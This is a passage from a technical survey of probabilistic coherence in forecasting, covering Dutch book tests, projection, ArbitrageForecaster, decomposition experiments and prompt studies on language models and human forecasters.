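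Other serious errors also pass the negation check. An overconfident forecaster who turns every 70% into 90% also turns every 30% into 10%, so each pair still adds up to 100%. The same is true of a forecaster who overestimates the probability of change and underestimates the probability of the status quo by the same amount.

Comparing a model's forecasts for an event and its negation catches a lean toward "yes" that is present whatever the question says. If the lean adds 10 percentage points to each forecast, the two forecasts will add up to 120% on average. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini the negated questions would help show whether their lean toward "yes" came from the wording or from overestimating how likely events are.

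### Coherence and accuracy in people

Psychologists studied whether coherence predicts accuracy in people long before anyone studied it in language models, and most of their studies found only a weak link. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, suspected that those studies had compared people who were too similar in ability. They gave probability puzzles to superforecasters, ordinary tournament forecasters and undergraduates.

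In one puzzle, 1% of women in a screening program have a certain cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Among superforecasters, 40% came within a percentage point of the right answer, compared with 18% of the ordinary forecasters and 11% of the students. Superforecasters also did significantly better than both groups on the four other puzzles of this kind.

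The results show that very accurate forecasters tend to reason more coherently, but they don't show that coherence caused the accuracy. The ordinary forecasters had no training in probability and worked alone, whereas superforecasters worked in teams. The puzzles also supplied all the numbers, so they tested whether people could apply the laws of probability, not whether people's own forecasts obeyed those laws.

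Coherence has proved more useful for deciding whose forecasts to trust. In several experiments that Mellers and colleagues review, researchers tested people's coherence and gave the more coherent people more weight in the combined forecast. This improved on a simple average by roughly 30% in the best cases, but some of the methods also adjusted each person's forecasts, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein have since developed a questionnaire for measuring coherence separately (*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, 2025).

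### Testing a whole set of forecasts at once

Checks on small groups of questions can miss a contradiction in the whole set. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election and each pair a 0% chance of both winning. Every pair passes the "and" check, yet the three candidates' probabilities add up to 150%.

A 1937 theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti covers every such case. It states that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, meaning a combination of bets at those odds that makes money whatever happens. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Isaiah Andrews proposed using the theorem to test language models. Andrews and Sarkar did so in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), with software that searches all possible combinations of bets for the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. The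 software bets at fixed prices, unlike the trader in the logarithmic measure.

Suppose the forecasts give 60% to an event and 60% to its negation. The trader sells a bet on each that pays 50 cents if it wins. The bets sell for 30 cents each and exactly one pays out, so the trader keeps 10 cents. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit always equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of forecasts, measured by the largest change to any single probability. Here the nearest coherent set is 50% and 50%, which moves each forecast by 10 percentage points.

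Because true probabilities are always coherent, the equivalence means that at least one of the forecasts must be wrong by at least the size of the profit. Suppose an AI research assistant says there is a 70% chance that a city's crime rate would have fallen without its new policing program. In a separate session, where it can't subtract its first answer from 100%, it gives a 55% chance that the rate would not have fallen. The two estimates add up to 125%, so at least one is off by at least 12.5 points, and we can tell this without a trial or any observation. A profit of zero, however, doesn't limit how large the errors could be.

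Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on next-day stock returns. For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, a model received the previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 events. The events covered every way of combining four ranges of returns, one of which was a fall of more than one standard deviation. The researchers asked each question in a new session.

| | Range across the 15 models | Pairs of models that it separates, out of 105 |
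|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit | 0.002 to 0.199 | 101 |
| Brier score | 0.197 to 0.216 | 32 |

The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had an impressive correlation of 0.91, but the task probably favors a close match. Next-day returns are nearly unpredictable, so forecasting them well mostly means calculating how often returns fall in each range. A model that does this arithmetic carefully will be both coherent and accurate. The most coherent model was gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, ahead of much newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Questions about politics or medicine can't be answered with a single calculation, so the two rankings may match less closely on them.

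Coherence also depended on the rest of the prompt. Adding a current news headline about the company made gpt-oss-120b less coherent, and irrelevant remarks could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold. One of the most damaging remarks was a note from a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. An assistant that passes consistency checks on bare questions may therefore fail them in conversation with a user.

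### When the forecasts obey the laws but make no sense

The forecasting company FutureSearch reports in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that frontier agents rarely fail simple checks outright. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found that most models correctly handled events that exclude or contain one another. However, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) lists contradictions as an important limitation of forecasting agents. It gives the example of asking separately for the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and the chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%, which cannot be higher.

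Much of this disagreement may be about how large a contradiction must be to matter. The average profit against gpt-oss-120b was 0.2 cents per dollar. Paleka and colleagues set their threshold at forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation, which would give 5 cents on the same scale. The best models can therefore be measurably incoherent and still pass nearly every simple check.

FutureSearch built a test for a subtler problem, in which forecasts obey the laws of probability but together imply something absurd. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts imply that if Russia does invade such a country, there is an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

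The test sorts an agent's questions into themes. For each theme, a reviewing model forms a single view of the world and revises the forecasts that don't fit it. It goes through the questions in date order so that later ones can't influence earlier ones. The agent's score is how far the reviewer moved its forecasts, in percentage points, averaged over all the questions, so a lower score means greater consistency.

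On 1,430 questions that nine agents had all answered, the agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 points per question, and was also the most accurate. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rankings by revision and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.85. The test, which uses no outcomes, separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier score separated 22.

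With nine agents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. Claude Opus 5 also had more recent training data than the others, although FutureSearch looked for leaked outcomes and found none. The larger uncertainty is whether the test measures only consistency. A reviewer that forecasts well may change numbers because it finds them implausible, as well as because they contradict each other. The score would then partly measure how far an agent's forecasts are from those of a second good forecaster. FutureSearch could check this by having the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones. If those revisions predicted accuracy equally well, consistency would explain little of the correlation.

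A single mistaken assumption can make many forecasts wrong but consistent with each other. For example, a model with no information about a ceasefire will give high probabilities to new attacks, more casualties and further arms deliveries, and these forecasts will be consistent. This weakens FutureSearch's argument that forecasts can be consistent and wrong only if they are all wrong in a coordinated way, which it considers unlikely when each one is reasonable by itself.

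This matters most for distant events, where FutureSearch considers consistency the best available signal for choosing an agent. Its test can run on questions about any year, but the correlation between consistency and accuracy was measured on questions that resolved within weeks or months. Forecasts about the 2040s depend more on a few shared assumptions, such as how fast the economy will grow. A wrong assumption can skew dozens of forecasts in the same direction without making them contradict each other.

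## Making related estimates agree: does enforcing coherence improve them?

When forecasts contradict each other, there is always a coherent set that would get a better total score whatever happens. De Finetti, whose theorem about bets underlies the Dutch book test, proved this for the Brier score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result to every continuous proper scoring rule, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) weakened the continuity condition. Coherent forecasts can still all be wrong, but no alternative set is certain to score at least as well.

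### Why the total score always improves

Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing. If the bill passes, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Moving both forecasts to 50% lowers the total to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If the bill fails, the two original errors swap and the totals are the same.

The reason is geometric. If we plot the two forecasts as the point (0.6, 0.6), the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the summed Brier score is the squared distance from the forecasts to the outcome that occurs. Every coherent pair lies on the straight line between the two outcomes. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on that line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the forecasts closer to both outcomes. With more events, the coherent sets of forecasts fill a solid shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and moving to the nearest point of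 the shape, called projection, brings the forecasts closer to every corner. Projection lowers the summed Brier score by at least the squared distance moved, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

For an event and its negation, projection is just averaging. If the model gives a 60% chance that the bill passes and a 60% chance that it fails, the second forecast implies a 40% chance that it passes. Projection averages the 60% and 40% to get 50%.

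Projection reduces the total squared error of incoherent estimates even if nobody will ever observe the outcome. In the policing example, the assistant gave a 70% chance that crime would have fallen without the program and a 55% chance that it would not have. Projection changes these to 57.5% and 42.5%, which lowers the total squared error by 0.031 whether or not crime would have fallen without the program.

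The best coherent set of forecasts depends on the scoring rule. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its negation become 94% and 6% under the Brier score, where the correction averages probabilities. They become 96.6% and 3.4% under the logarithmic score, where it averages log odds.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the total error across the questions, so the error on any one question can still rise. If the bill passes, moving the first forecast from 60% to 50% raises its squared error from 0.16 to 0.25. Someone who only wanted to know whether the bill would pass has then received a worse answer, even though the total error fell.

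Making estimates coherent doesn't always improve them. Changing the probabilities that the bill passes and that it fails from 60% each to 90% and 10% also removes the contradiction, but if the bill fails, the total squared error rises from 0.52 to 1.62.

The guaranteed gain is also tiny when the forecasts are nearly coherent, because it depends on the square of their distance from a coherent set. If the forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 110%, projection improves the pair's average Brier score by 0.0025. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment on stock returns, forecasts from the most coherent model, gpt-oss-120b, were on average within 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set, so the guaranteed gain is at most 0.000004 per question. When they asked the same model about returns on a single day ten years ahead, the distance was about 0.8 points, and the guaranteed gain is still at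 most 0.00006. Forecasts from the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, were 20 points away, for a guaranteed gain of about 0.003 per question.

Actual gains can be larger than the guaranteed minimum, so experiments have to show how much coherence is worth in practice.

### Correcting people's judgments

Besides giving more coherent people more weight in a group's average, researchers have adjusted each person's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, a method called projection. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) tried both on general-knowledge questions. Projection improved accuracy, and weighting improved it substantially further. Weighting also helped in a much larger data set of nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people, described in *Aggregating Large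 Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found mixed results in a test of 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a detained man from a region with four tribes. They were told each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe, and which of those characteristics the man had. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

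Half of the analysts had just learned a standard intelligence technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, and used it on the task. Their four probabilities added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% for the other half, though the difference could be due to chance. But when the same analysts estimated the probabilities that the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two answers added up to nearly 100%. Splitting a possibility into parts makes people give it a higher total probability, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.

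Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy as the average distance from the Bayesian answers. The table compares the analysts with random numbers between 0 and 1.

| | Analysts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| After projection | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Projection reduced the analysts' error by 35% and the error of random estimates by about as much. Most of the benefit therefore came from bringing the total down to 100%, which takes no knowledge of the case. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an error of 0.135, slightly lower than the analysts' error after correction. Projection lowers all four probabilities by the same amount unless one reaches zero, so it can't improve their order. Averaging all 50 corrected sets reduced the error to 0.09, and larger groups ranked the tribes better.

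Weighting analysts by coherence did slightly worse than a plain average. Each analyst's weight was e^(−5 × distance), where distance is how far projection moved their four probabilities. Someone who answered 50% four times would have a distance of 0.5 and a weight of 0.08. Someone who knew just as little but answered 25% four times would have a weight of 1. Four numbers from one task may be too few to distinguish people who reason well from people who only make their numbers add up.

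### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues turned their measure of inconsistency into a correction method for language models, called ArbitrageForecaster. It answers a question in five steps:

1. The model forecasts the question.
2. Software generates the related questions needed for one of the consistency checks, such as the question's negation.
3. The model forecasts each of them separately.
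4. Software finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against these forecasts.
5. The method returns the new probability for the original question and discards the others. If there is another check to apply, it starts from the new probability, with extra weight for the forecasts already combined in it.

For example, if the model gives 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another, the method averages the log odds and returns 55.5%.

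The corrected forecasts can still contradict each other. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it and 70% to a rewording of the second version. For the first question, the method averages the first two forecasts and returns about 55%. For the second, it averages the last two and returns about 65%. Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the method to its own output, so that the forecasts in steps 1 and 3 had already been corrected. They call the number of layers of correction the depth.

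They tested the method on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using questions generated from news articles. The table shows the average guaranteed profit on several checks and the Brier score on the original questions. A lower profit means the forecasts are more coherent. They could not nest the expected-evidence check, so they applied it up to four times in a row with new related questions.

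| Correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, depth 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, depth 4 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, depth 1 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.028 | 0.176 |
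| Paraphrase, depth 4 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase, depth 4 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence, once | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.172 |
| Expected evidence, four times | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction made the model more coherent on the check it targeted, but the effects on other checks varied. Correcting for negation at depth 4 made the forecasts less accurate and more than doubled the violations of the conditional check, which had been one of the best predictors of accuracy.

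The expected-evidence correction did best, reducing violations on all ten checks and lowering the Brier score by 0.013. However, it combines four forecasts, while the uncorrected model makes only one, and Paleka and colleagues did not compare it with a plain average of four runs. They conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

It can also be very expensive. Applying all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question at depth 1, and each additional level of depth multiplies that by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that with GPT-4o mini, each question would cost about 2 cents at depth 1 and about $2,500 at depth 4, which would take nearly 6 million calls.

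### When one estimate is better than the other

The theorem guarantees a better total score, but correcting for negation worsened the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.204. This is possible because the Brier score covered only the original questions. If the model forecast the negated questions less accurately, the correction averaged the original estimates with less accurate ones. If the correction had averaged probabilities instead of log odds, a result of 0.204 would imply a score of at least 0.223 on the negated questions.

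Data from a much newer model fit this explanation. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 searched for news and answered 1,587 questions from ForecastBench along with their negations. A question and its negation are equally hard in principle, but the model's Brier score was 0.152 on the originals and 0.176 on the negations. The mean squared gap between each pair's total and 100% was 0.047. By the rule for averages, giving the two forecasts equal weight would score

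(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 = 0.1524

on the original questions. That is slightly worse than leaving them alone, although the average score for both kinds of question would improve from 0.164 to 0.152.

Unequal weights can avoid this loss. Suppose an assistant researches a bill and estimates a 60% chance that it will pass, with a typical error of 5 percentage points. In another session, it quickly estimates a 60% chance that the bill will fail, with a typical error of 15 points. The table shows the expected squared distance from the true probability, assuming the two errors are independent and both average zero.

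| Treatment | Chance of passing | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the researched answer | 60% | 0.0025 |
| Keep the quick answer | 40% | 0.0225 |
| Average them equally | 50% | 0.0063 |
| Weight them by reliability | 58% | 0.0023 |

Averaging the two estimates equally gives more than twice the expected squared error of the researched answer alone. Under the same assumptions, an equal average is less accurate than the better estimate whenever the worse one's expected squared error is more than three times as large. The ideal weights are inversely proportional to those errors, here 9 to 1 in favor of the researched answer, but they improve on that answer only a little.

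It is hard to know which estimate is more reliable. In the election example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the model gives the candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it worse. These cases can't be distinguished from the probabilities alone, but the evidence behind the forecasts might help. For example, one forecast could rest on recent polls and the other on a general impression of the economy.

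### Letting a model compare the reasoning

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tests this idea with a method that has three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original: its negation, a set of alternatives exactly one of which must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. With the original, this makes about seven questions on average.
2. GPT-5.1 researches each question separately and gives a probability and its reasons.
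3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, reads all the probabilities and reasons together and produces a new forecast for each question.

The researchers trained the smaller model on earlier ForecastBench questions, with about equal penalties for poor Brier scores on questions with known outcomes, contradictions between the new forecasts, and large departures from GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

On the test questions, the Brier score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1375, or 9.3% (p = 0.001). The next table compares this with simpler methods and with versions of the method that each omit one component. Each figure is the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. The third column covers negations and sets of alternatives, and the last covers chains of events.

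| Method | Brier score | Totals that should be 100% | Order within chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
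| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Coherence explains little of the gain in accuracy. Removing the penalty for contradictions left the Brier score about the same (p = 0.70), and so did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the original (p = 0.78). Removing the reasons eliminated most of the gain. The smaller model apparently became more accurate by learning from past outcomes how to weigh GPT-5.1's evidence, much as a supervisor does, and it could do this whether or not the estimates contradicted each other.

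The full method's lead over a plain average of ten runs could also be due to chance (p = 0.21). But it needs about seven researched forecasts per question instead of ten, and its forecasts contradict each other much less. Consistency matters to anyone using several forecasts in one decision, since nobody can plan a budget around both a 60% chance that a grant is renewed and a 60% chance that it isn't.

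The two methods that removed every contradiction were significantly less accurate than the full method. GPT-5.1 made its forecasts worse when told to reconcile them, but it was given only the probabilities and the rules they had to obey. In a separate test, it was also given the reasons for the forecasts and was not told to satisfy the rules exactly. It then lowered the Brier score by 5.8% but removed few of the contradictions.

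### Asking together and training for coherence

Asking related questions together is the easiest way to get coherent answers. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, gpt-oss-120b's incoherence nearly vanished. Averaging five runs of each question helped much less, because the model gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the questions.

However, a model that sees a question and its negation together can simply subtract its first answer from 100%. This hides any contradiction that separate answers would have revealed, so the user gets no warning that the estimates may be unreliable. An assistant could instead answer the questions separately, check for contradictions, and do more research when it finds a large one.

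Developers could also train models to be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a training penalty. This penalty can be calculated without knowing outcomes, so the training could include questions about the 2040s. *Revealed Rationality* reviews several experiments in which training made models more coherent, but warns that the resulting probabilities could still be arbitrary.

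Any such penalty therefore has to be combined with a reward for accuracy, as it was in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. The penalty in that paper made the forecasts more coherent but did not measurably change their accuracy.

Training for accuracy alone also makes forecasts somewhat more coherent. The version without the penalty still removed about half of the violations in the totals. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on outcomes, the guaranteed profit fell by 75% on the "and" check, 67% on the consequence check and 33% on the paraphrase check, though it rose on the negation check. Forecasts that keep getting better must eventually become more coherent, because the true probabilities are coherent. More coherent forecasts are not necessarily more accurate, but on questions without outcomes a developer can train only for coherence.

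## Breaking questions into parts and prompting for structured reasoning

If a set of forecasts is coherent, anyone can calculate some of them from the others. Decomposition relies on this: a forecaster estimates the parts of a question separately and computes the answer from them. The word covers four procedures, which go wrong in different ways:

- Multiplying quantities. The number of households in a city, times the share that own a dog, times the vet visits per dog, gives the number of vet visits.
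- Chaining conditional probabilities. The chance that a bill leaves committee, times the chance that it passes if it does, times the chance that the president signs it if it passes, gives the chance that it becomes law.
- Listing scenarios. The forecaster writes down the ways an event could happen and adds up their probabilities.
- Updating step by step. The forecaster starts from a base rate and adjusts it for each piece of evidence.

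### When multiplying parts beats a guess

Estimates of large quantities can be wrong by a factor of 5 or 50, so it makes sense to measure their errors as logarithms of ratios. Suppose a direct guess has a typical error of S on this scale, and the forecaster could instead multiply k factors, each with an independent error of s. The error of the product is s√k, so decomposition helps if

s√k < S.

For example, a direct guess that is typically off by a factor of 5 has a log error of S = ln 5 = 1.61. If four factors are each typically off by a factor of 1.5 (s = 0.41), their product has a log error of 0.81, so it is typically off by a factor of only 2.25. The product would be no better than the direct guess if each of the four were typically off by a factor of about 2.2.

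The gain depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all four factors are too high by a factor of 1.5, the product is too high by 1.5⁴, or 5.1, and the forecaster would have done as well to guess the answer directly. If each of k factors has a typical error of s on a log scale, and any two errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of the product is s√(k(1 + (k − 1)r)). In the example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the typical error from a factor of 2.25, the value for independent errors, to 3.6.

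Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested the method on 151 students. About half estimated quantities directly. The others estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, many of them percentages, and the researchers calculated the answers from those estimates. The table shows the factor by which the median answer was wrong in two of the three groups, one of which could win cash prizes for accuracy.

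| Quantity | Prizes, direct | Prizes, in parts | No prizes, direct | No prizes, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| High school dropouts in a year | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid color film used | 10.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 18.0 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 831 | 148 | 351 | 185 |

Across all three groups, decomposition did worse in only one of 13 comparisons. It helped most with the quantities people knew least about, which fits the rule because S is large for those quantities. Language models usually have to invent their own parts. In a small side test, 11 students who had to do the same did slightly worse than 11 who received the researchers' parts, though the difference could be due to chance.

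Later experiments were less favorable. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave ten problems to 280 people. Decomposition reduced the error on five of the six problems with answers in the millions or billions. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, it cut the average error from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But it increased the error on three of the four problems with small answers. Direct estimates of yearly immigration from Argentina were off by a factor of 4.9, and decomposed ones by a factor of 47. People were as uncertain about each part of that problem as about the whole, so s was as large as S and multiplying the parts could only increase the error.

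The median improvement on the large quantities was about fourfold, found by dividing one error factor by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as about twentyfold because they subtracted the factors instead. In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor (2001) advises people to decompose only when they can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole, and to try several decompositions of the same problem and combine the results.

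Most forecasting questions leave less room for such gains, because nobody can be wrong by a factor of 93 about an event that has a 50% chance. Very small probabilities are more like the large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of a person's chance of dying from botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. Few people could guess that directly, but many could estimate it from the number of deaths and the size of the population.

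### Chains that are too low and lists that are too high

Small errors compound quickly in a long chain. Five steps with an 80% chance each give an overall probability of 33%, while five steps at 90% give 59%. A forecaster who is too cautious about one step is probably too cautious about the others, so these errors cancel less than independent errors, where some estimates would be too high and others too low.

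Hedging can cause a much larger error when a model multiplies estimates for the parts of a question than when it answers the question directly. Suppose a model hedges by shrinking the log odds of every forecast, so that it gives 80% when the evidence supports 90%. If an event requires five steps, each with a 90% chance given that the earlier ones happened, its true probability is 59%. The model would give 56% if asked about the event directly, but 33% if it multiplied its 80% estimates for the five steps.

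A chain also gives too low an answer if the forecaster forgets that each step is conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose a bill must clear three votes, each with a 60% chance of success on its own. Multiplying gives 22%. But if the same majority decides all three, winning the first vote might raise the chance of winning each later one to 90%, which would make the right answer 49%.

Finally, a chain describes only one route to the event. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) gave its model a worked example, set in August 2022, about how Kamala Harris might become the Democratic nominee in 2024. The example listed two routes: President Biden could decide not to run, or he could die in office. Biden ran, won the primaries and then withdrew, so a forecaster who had carefully estimated both routes would still have missed the one that happened.

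Listing more routes addresses that problem but can make the total too high, because of the unpacking effect seen in the intelligence analysts' estimates. Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue in *Support Theory* that the effect arises because people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to death from "a natural cause", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. One explanation is that the longer description reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. But mentioning only unusual examples can lower the judged probability instead. Tversky and Koehler also found that unpacking the alternative to an event lowers the event's judged probability.

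The inflation grows with the length of the list. If a forecaster overestimates each of five routes by 3 percentage points, the total is 15 points too high. Tversky and Koehler found that the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask how many of 100 similar cases would turn out a certain way.

There is a safer way to use scenarios. The forecaster divides the future into a few cases that cover everything, estimates the answer in each, and weights the answers by the probabilities of the cases. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyzes how the number of cases affects the precision of the result. Suppose a party has a 60% chance of keeping its majority, and a bill has an 80% chance of passing if it does and 30% if it doesn't. The overall chance is

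0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

Because the weights must add up to 100%, the forecaster can't overstate the probability of every case at once. Errors in the weights also shrink instead of growing when the cases are combined. If the true chance of keeping the majority is 50%, the answer changes by only 5 points, to 55%.

### Prompts that tell a model how to reason

The IARPA tournament's scenario course taught people to draw decision trees, and its CHAMPS KNOW lessons taught them to start from comparison classes. The simplest way to give a language model the same advice is to write it into the prompt.

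Pratt and colleagues tested a version of decomposition with PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. The model forecast 78 events from Google's internal prediction market, using the information it had at the start of August. It listed sequences of events that would lead to "yes" and others that would lead to "no", then gave a probability without multiplying any probabilities together.

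PaLM 2 had a worse Brier score with decomposition (0.190) than with a basic prompt that only described the event (0.122). The basic prompt scored well largely because about three-quarters of the events did not happen, and with that prompt PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities to almost everything, including the opposites of the same events.

Decomposition raised the predicted probabilities, which improved the score on events that happened (from 0.341 to 0.238) but worsened it on events that didn't (from 0.050 to 0.173). When Pratt and colleagues weighted the two kinds of event equally, the score was slightly worse with decomposition (0.205) than without it (0.196).

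The decomposition prompt also told the model to act as an expert forecaster. A prompt with that instruction but no decomposition scored 0.210 with equal weights, so listing sequences made little difference by itself. The rise in probabilities resembles the unpacking effect, but asking PaLM 2 to explain its answer also raised the probabilities.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 ForecastBench questions without search. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements.

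| Instruction added to the question | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Estimate each period before the deadline, then combine them | −0.008 |
| Imagine that the event has happened, then that it hasn't, and explain why | −0.008 |
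| Compare several classes of similar events | −0.004 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Decompose the event | +0.007 |
| Estimate the main components and combine them | +0.008 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it for each piece of information | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select the best | +0.033 |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis, which didn't account for the same questions and models appearing many times, also found significant improvements from the two prompts about similar cases and from one that told the model to state a guiding principle. The experiment could easily have missed small gains, because each estimate had a standard error of about 0.005. For comparison, averaging ten runs of the AIA Forecaster improved its score by only 0.004.

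The summary statistics help explain why the Bayesian prompt did so badly. If x is the forecast minus 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 + x² − x when the event happens and 0.25 + x² + x when it doesn't. The x² term grows as forecasts move further from 50%, so moving them reduces the average error only if they move in the right direction often enough. The average of x² was about 0.036 with the plain request and 0.063 with the Bayesian prompt, and that increase of 0.027 accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts further from 50% without improving the models' ability to tell which events would happen.

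Telling the models to reason step by step also raised the average of x², by about 0.017, but did not make the score worse, so boldness alone doesn't explain the Bayesian prompt's worse score. The Bayesian prompt told the models to update their forecasts for each new piece of information, but they couldn't search, so nothing they considered was new. They may have adjusted the forecast several times for facts that overlapped or that their starting estimate already reflected. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it.

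In a second experiment, they tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the most promising instructions, others came from earlier research, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools wrote a few. None of the prompts helped significantly. Combining all the promising instructions drawn from research on people improved the score by 0.009, no more than some of those instructions had achieved on their own.

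One prompt made forecasts significantly worse, raising the Brier score by 0.023, although superforecasters had written it. The model first gave odds for the event, then thought of two or three statements that would change those odds if true. It gave new odds assuming each statement, and finally considered all the odds together. But the prompt didn't instruct the model to estimate how likely the statements were, so the model had no proper way to weight the new odds. Forecasts made with this prompt averaged 50%, while each model's average across all prompts was between about 41% and 45%.

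### What changes with stronger models

All the models in these experiments are now old, and they had little information to reason about. Metaculus reports that prompts matter less for stronger models. Its standard bots use a short prompt that has changed little since 2024. The prompt tells the model to consider the time left and the outcome if nothing changes, describe one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes", and give extra weight to the status quo. Because all the standard bots use this prompt, comparing them shows which models forecast well but not whether describing the scenarios helps.

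The rest of the system seems to matter more than it used to. The best of these simple bots came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that fall, and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. In fall 2025, 39 developers told Metaculus how they had built their bots. From their answers and the tournament results, Metaculus concluded that the choice of scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models. Scaffolding is the software around a model that runs its searches, stores its notes and combines its forecasts.

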